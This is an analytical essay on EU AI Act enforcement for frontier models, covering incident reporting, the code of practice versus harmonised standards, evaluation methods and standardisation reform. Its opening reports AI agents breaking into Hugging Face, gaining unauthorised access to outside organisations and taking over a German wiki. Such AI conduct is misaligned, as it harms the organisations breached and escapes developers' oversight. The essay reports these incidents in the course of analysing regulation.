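The requests followed a series of incidents. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI revealed five days later that the attack came from its own models during an internal test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. In a separate case, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

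Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report of 14 October that the AI Office had sent the two companies requests about these incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen again listed security, outside evaluation and monitoring as the subjects, so these may be the August requests and not a new round.

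### Whether the rules cover unreleased models

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies this as a gap in the law.

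OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The case for reporting is easier to make because the breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had apparently released. If the breach had involved only the research model, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

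Signatories would find that argument harder to make. The chapter applies to the whole life of a model, including development before release, and the commitment on incidents repeats this. A signatory that kept quiet about such a breach would struggle to claim it was following the code. But the Commission can presumably fine a company only for breaking the Act, so if the Act does not cover the model, the Commission may be unable to fine a signatory for breaking the code.

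Another OpenAI incident report concerned the German wiki mentioned in The Next Web's title. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over the site. The case shows the weakness of starting deadlines when a company becomes aware of an incident, because OpenAI could have met every deadline in the chapter even if the agents had been running the site for months.

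On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told companies to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But a request for information is only an early step, and by early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly announced any proceedings or fines against a model provider under these rules.

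### What outsiders know about compliance

There is little public evidence on whether signatories keep their commitments. For each measure in the safety part of the code's third draft, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from leading companies' public documents that describe a relevant commitment or practice.

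The study's method helps identify which of the draft's measures had a precedent in the industry. It cannot establish compliance, because a company may not do what it has published, or may do more. The study also came out on 11 July 2025, one day after the final text replaced the draft.

OpenAI published its own account a year later, shortly before enforcement began, explaining how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The AI Office and the public can use it to see how OpenAI interprets its commitments, but it is a self-assessment.

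GovAI's report on biological risk is more critical. Besides the problem of comparing companies, it found that evaluations mostly cover a model's standard public version. They less consistently cover "trusted access" programmes, which let selected customers use a model under different conditions. For example, a company might test a version that refuses dangerous biology questions and then give a laboratory one that answers them. The report also found little visibility into how companies monitor and respond to worrying results, and it made nine recommendations for better assessment and reporting.

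The AI Office can see much more than these researchers because it receives the full frameworks and model reports, and it may eventually gain even closer access. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, and in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the office invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk.

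## Whether formal standards bodies can handle frontier-model risks

JTC 21's delays are only indirect evidence of whether formal standards bodies can handle frontier AI. The committee missed two deadlines and had one cited standard by December 2026, while thirteen experts wrote a full set of rules for frontier models in under a year. But JTC 21 has never tried to write rules for frontier models, because the Commission limited both of its standardisation requests to high-risk systems. The delays are a fair guide to how a large committee copes with new and politically sensitive subjects, but they are poor evidence of how specialists in model testing would do if CEN and CENELEC gave them a subject of their own.

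The Commission could have first tested standards for general-purpose models on energy use, which is far easier to measure than a model's ability to help someone build a weapon. The documents on energy use that it left out of both requests were also meant to cover the development of these models, according to the original Article 40 as reproduced by Springlex (2024).

### Speed

The usual comparison is between about 41 months for EN 18286, from the first request to citation, and just over nine months for the code, from the opening meeting to the final text. These periods start and end at different stages, so the table measures both documents from the first formal step to the Commission's acceptance.

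| Stage | EN 18286 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Before drafting began | About 17 months | 2 months |
| Drafting | About 12 months | Just over 9 months, including three rounds of comments |
| Public enquiry, corrections and vote | About 8½ months | None |
| Commission's assessment | About 3 months | About 3 weeks |
| Total | About 41 months | About 12 months |

Most of the gap between the code's timeline and the standard's comes from the wait before the standard was drafted and the votes afterwards. The Act was not yet final for much of that wait, whereas the code was drafted after the Act was final. The code took 12 months from the Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024, and the standard took 26.

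The committee compares even less favourably with the code when scope is considered. EN 18286 mostly covers one article of the Act, while the code covers all the Act's requirements for model providers, from copyright to cyberattacks. However, the working group that wrote EN 18286 was also drafting the standards on risk management and conformity assessment.

The number of firms affected is a better excuse for the standards bodies. The chairs of the code expected 5 to 15 companies to have models with systemic risk, few enough to meet together. A quality management standard has to work for a CV-screening firm, a maker of medical scanners and possibly thousands of others, any of which may have reason to object to its wording.

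Voting also lengthens the formal process. National standards bodies rejected the first public draft of EN 18286, and revising it and voting again took another 20 weeks. Nobody knows whether the code of practice would have survived a similar vote, but the disputes over discrimination and outside evaluators suggest that it would have failed at the first attempt. The longer procedure leads to a presumption of conformity, which the code lacks, and it is reasonable to take more care over a text that constrains the regulator.

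With these corrections the committee still comes out slower, though by a factor of a little over two and not four or more.

Standards have been slow in other fields too, and Smith lists similar trouble with those for medical devices, machinery and radio equipment. Certain cybersecurity duties for radio equipment had no harmonised standard until 2025, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, reports in *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* that the Commission counts long delays in standard-setting among the "Terrible Ten" barriers in the single market. The Commission puts the average time to develop a standard at six years, so EN 18286 was quick by comparison.

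The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives the publication date as 18 November 2026, about 23 months after that law on the security of digital products entered into force. EN 18286 also took about 23 months, measured from the AI Act's entry into force to the standard's final approval. Two cases are limited evidence, but two years is a sensible guess for a first standard when both the law and the subject are new.

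Two years is tolerable for hiring software but a long time for frontier models. In December 2020, OpenAI's most capable public model was GPT-3, and a regulator using a test designed around GPT-3 would learn almost nothing about a model that can work as an agent for a day. The slow pace of standard-setting is therefore a strong argument against formal standards that contain particular tests, but a much weaker one against standards on matters that change slowly, such as who may have access to a model's weights.

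### Expertise

Outsiders can't tell who in JTC 21 has worked on dangerous-capability evaluation, meaning tests of whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, because CEN and CENELEC keep the experts' affiliations private. The Commission's two requests, which are public, oblige the standards bodies to bring in expertise on fundamental rights and data protection, but neither mentions weapons, autonomous models or large-scale manipulation. The nearest subject is cybersecurity, where the experts' task is to work out how to protect an AI system from attackers and does not cover whether a model could itself attack a hospital.

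The experience of the code's thirteen chairs and vice-chairs is easier to check because the AI Office published their names. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical measures, and Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, helped write *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper that argued for testing models for dangerous capabilities. Nitarshan Rajkumar, another vice-chair, had helped set up the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models. Other chairs came from law or politics, so only some of the thirteen had direct experience of the subject. The chairs and vice-chairs could also question the participating companies that run such tests.

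One reply is that a committee's membership depends on what it is working on. Specialists in biological risk had no reason to give their spare time to a standard for logging. If the Commission asked for a standard on model evaluation, some of them would join, and CEN and CENELEC could set up a separate working group for them. Even the British institute's staff could take part, since the UK's standards body is still a member of CEN.

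That reply is right in principle, but qualified experts are scarcer than it implies. Model providers told the code's chairs that qualified evaluators were hard to find, and many of the most experienced people work for the developers whose models the standard would cover. National standards bodies also charge for membership and don't pay participants for their time. EU money helps a little. According to the European Commission, the StandICT fellowship scheme has given more than €7 million to over 900 standards experts, less than €8,000 each on average. The Commission also gives CEN and CENELEC grants that they can use to hire experts where technical knowledge is missing. For frontier evaluation, these grants look far more useful than waiting for volunteers.

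The expertise gap is therefore real but can be fixed, though not without drawbacks. An appointed group has the advantage that its members are chosen for their knowledge, whereas a committee mostly gets the people whose employers send them.

### Tests that change with every model

Under the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, tests should be appropriate and reproducible. A test is reproducible if another laboratory can repeat it on the same model and get the same result. Developers replace frontier evaluations as models improve, but whether a test will still be useful for next year's model is a separate question from whether it is reproducible.

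Reproducibility in the narrow sense is achievable, but it requires some statistics because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model breaks into a practice network in 20 of 100 attempts, its true success rate is probably between about 12% and 28%. With 1,000 attempts at the same rate, the range narrows to about 17.5% to 22.5%. A standard could specify the number of attempts, the exact version of the model and how to report the range, and these requirements would remain valid after the practice network became outdated.

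Testers' skill is hard to specify in a standard. Two teams can get very different results from the same model if one gives it better tools or instructions. The code therefore requires testers to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. A fixed script would be easier to repeat, but it would measure what the model does for an unimaginative tester, while the regulator needs to know what the model could do for someone trying to misuse it.

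Publishing a standard can also make its tests less reliable for frontier models, a problem that product standards rarely have. Test questions can end up in a model's training data, whereas publishing the dimensions of the toy-safety cylinder doesn't make that test less reliable. Publishing some biological tests would also reveal which dangerous problems are worth solving. Yet the law is moving towards more openness for cited standards, for good reasons. One solution is to follow exam boards, which publish the syllabus and marking rules but keep each year's questions secret. A standard would then describe what a good test must be like, and an evaluator or the AI Office would hold the tests themselves.

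This is a process standard like JTC 21's EN 18286, whose draft leaves the tests and limits to the provider. The same design could work for models. The Commission would have the same reason as before to relax the checklist's rule against requirements on the company, because Article 55 regulates what providers do.

If a frontier company fully followed a cited process standard and still released a dangerous model, the AI Office would have to presume that the company had met the duties the standard covered. The code also consists mostly of process, but under it the office can read the same documents and conclude that the company's limit was too lax. A text that leaves the hard decisions to the company is therefore safer without a presumption of conformity. This seems a more serious objection to a standard for frontier models than the complaint about changing tests.

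JTC 21's existing draft standards would not cover frontier-model risks. In its 2025 standardisation request, the European Commission notes that the essential requirements apply in light of a system's intended purpose. The maker of a CV-screening tool knows what to test because the tool has a specific purpose. A frontier model has no single purpose, and the risks in the code of practice arise mostly from uses the developer never intended.

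### National votes and appointed chairs

In principle, the formal standards process has a stronger claim to legitimacy than the code of practice. *Standard Setting*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists six steps, two of which give national standards bodies a say: the enquiry and the formal vote. Those bodies used that say to reject the draft standard on quality management. Participants in the code's drafting process had no vote, and the AI Office chose the people who wrote the text.

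The code was easier to follow than the standards work because its drafts were public until the last round. JTC 21's papers require a login, which is partly why the European Ombudsman asked the Commission in November 2026 to press for more transparency. Companies also belong to many of the bodies that cast national votes, so these are not votes by citizens.

Civil society groups tend to distrust both arrangements, and have complained about corporate influence in JTC 21 and about the code's treatment of discrimination. In CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, the consumer organisation ANEC insists that standardisation must remain a "technical tool that follows political decisions", and that the Commission must keep final responsibility for whether standards comply with EU law and fundamental rights.

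ANEC was writing about the standards system in general, but its principle is hard to apply to frontier models because lawmakers have not made the political decision. The Act requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risk but does not specify how much risk may remain. Someone has to decide whether, for example, a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that a model contributes to a mass-casualty attack is tolerable. Neither a delegate from a national standards body nor a computer scientist appointed by the AI Office has a mandate to decide that. The code leaves the decision to each company. JTC 21 would probably do the same, judging by the quality management draft, in which the CV firm chooses its own limit for bias.

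If the EU wants a common limit, either the legislature should set it or the Commission should, using the common rules that Article 56 allows. Member states' representatives, who at least answer to elected governments, must vote on those rules.

### Keeping the text up to date

The Commission has promised to review the code at least every two years, so a review is due by the summer of 2027. Between reviews, the AI Office can issue templates and guidance, as it did with the incident report form, and signatories can settle smaller questions in their taskforce. Parts of the safety chapter also stay current without amendment. Evaluations must keep up with the forefront of research, so a company can't satisfy the chapter in 2027 with tests from 2025. A harmonised standard would lag behind research because it has to rest on established practice.

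To revise a standard, the committee has to take the new version through much the same steps as the first, and the Commission can't correct even a sentence by itself. The cement standard is the extreme example of how long a revision can take.

One advantage of standards is that a firm loses its presumption of conformity if it keeps to an old version after the Commission withdraws the reference to it. But an update to the code binds only those who sign it again. If the 2027 review added a fifth compulsory risk, a signatory that disliked the addition could stay with the old text or leave, and it would then have to justify its own approach under the Act. The code's looser system may well be quicker, but no review has yet tested that.

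### What ISO and IEC offer

International AI standards mostly concern organisations and AI systems in general. Anthropic, a frontier developer, was certified under the best known of them, ISO/IEC 42001, in January 2025. The certificate means that an auditor found a working management system, but it doesn't establish whether any particular model is safe.

The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the quality management standard because it focuses on risks to the organisation, while the AI Act focuses on risks to people. That mismatch would be worse for frontier models. If a company's model helped someone carry out a chemical attack, nearly all the harm would fall on people with no connection to the company.

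ISO and IEC work on testing is more promising. Their joint project on evaluating language systems, ISO/IEC 23282, is among the drafts JTC 21 plans to use. ISO and IEC have also started a document on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as part of their ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI. These projects could supply shared vocabulary and rules for running and recording tests. They don't specify which dangers to test for or which results should stop a release, so a European standard on models could build on them but would still be needed.

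They are worth having all the same, because a developer that sells everywhere would rather run one set of tests than five.

### Turning the code into a standard

The Act lets companies rely on the code of practice only until a harmonised standard exists, so it contains the basic plan for converting the code into a standard. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is holding back technical standards for general-purpose models to test the code first.

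It makes sense to write the code before the standard, provided that somebody tests whether the code's measures work. A standard is supposed to record practice that works, and the code has been enforceable only since August 2026. But most of the evidence is in confidential reports to the AI Office. Unless the office publishes at least a summary of what it learns, the experts who write the standard will have to guess which measures helped.

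To convert the code into a standard, CEN and CENELEC would also need a request, and then a text that separates requirements from advice. A larger obstacle is the checklist's rule that a standard should avoid interpreting the law. The code interprets the law throughout. For example, its list of four compulsory risks is an interpretation of what the Act means by systemic risk. Such passages would have to move into Commission guidance or the law itself before a committee could write the rest.

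Some parts of the code are much readier than others. The table is an assessment based on the code's content and the Commission's criteria, not an official plan.

| Part of the code | Ready for a standard? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption, access reviews and staff checks | Yes | Few; established security standards already cover much of this |
| Incident reports and record-keeping | Mostly | The deadlines interpret the Act's "without undue delay" |
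| Format of evaluation results | Soon | Companies report in different ways and would have to agree |
| Skills and independence of evaluators | Partly | There are few evaluators, and some depend on developers for income |
| Tests for a particular dangerous ability | No | They age quickly and lose value once public |
| How much risk is acceptable | No | It is a political decision |
| Copyright measures | Partly | A dispute over rights more than a technical matter |

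Some recent research supports starting in the middle of the table. A standard on format would ease the problem that GovAI found in comparing biological evaluations and let the AI Office compare two companies' results directly, though it would not establish which result is safe. Martino Lena's proposed taxonomy would also suit a standards committee, since such committees have always been good at agreeing on terms. Repeating the mapping by Stelling, Yang and their colleagues with the code's final text would give a committee a first idea of what the industry already does.

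Converting the code into standards piece by piece would carry a legal risk, because the Act could be read to mean that providers can no longer rely on the code once any standard for models appears. Legislators should resolve this ambiguity before the Commission requests even a modest standard on security.

Developers have reasons both to want and to resist a formal standard. A cited standard would give them a presumption of conformity, and those that send staff to JTC 21 would help draft it. But it would be harder to renegotiate than a code whose supervisor chairs a taskforce with them. In public they have argued mainly about the code's content, with Meta refusing it and xAI accepting only the safety chapter. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025), writing about EU product law in general, defends the formal system and accepts common specifications only as a fallback under strict criteria,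 never as a "parallel system". This position is unsurprising for an industry with a large share of the committee seats, but a Commission text would also lack the companies' practical knowledge.

### The proposed new regulation

In October 2026 the Commission proposed to replace Regulation 1025/2012, the law behind the EU's standards system. The proposal is part of what the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls the "European product act", a group of three initiatives that also covers the general framework for product rules and market surveillance. Adach explains that the old regulation had adapted poorly to fast-moving technology, especially software, and that the legal status of harmonised standards was somewhat uncertain.

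The main changes, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), are:

- clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests
- common specifications as a "targeted fallback"
- wider use of technical specifications from outside the formal system, under certain conditions
- interim documents that can support conformity before a full standard is ready
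- a role for other standards developers where the need is urgent or highly specialised
- stronger duties on participation and transparency, and free access to standards developed under EU law.

The Commission wants an expert centre to steer standard-setting across policy fields, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

Deadlines alone would do little for frontier models, since JTC 21 had deadlines and missed them. The provisions on outside specifications and specialised developers matter more. They might allow the Commission to adopt a document that evaluation experts had written elsewhere, perhaps even parts of the code, instead of waiting for a committee to draft one. They would also bring back the problem of balance between companies and outsiders. Few organisations know how to test a model for dangerous biological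 capabilities, and if the Commission turned to one funded by AI companies, those companies would again be writing their own rules, with fewer outsiders involved than at JTC 21.

The most interesting proposal is to use interim documents. A short text on evaluation methods that expired after a year or two would suit the subject much better than a standard meant to last. Its value would depend on its legal effect. If it carried a full presumption of conformity, the AI Office would have to accept the weaknesses of an unfinished text.

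Before the proposal, ANEC had warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. It wants a permanent team inside the Commission, rather than outside consultants, to assess standards, roughly as the AI Office now does for the AI standards. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, three small-business organisations welcome the proposal's aims but call for stronger representation of small firms. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) had cautioned earlier, in *Common Specifications*, that extending common specifications to more laws ahead of the reform could cause fragmentation. It also noted that questions about copyright in such texts remain unresolved.

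The Commission estimates that the proposed changes to standard-setting would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. If it finishes its first review of the code of practice in the summer of 2027 and then requests a standard for models, it would cite that standard around the end of 2030 at the pace of EN 18286, or in 2031 at the reformed average.
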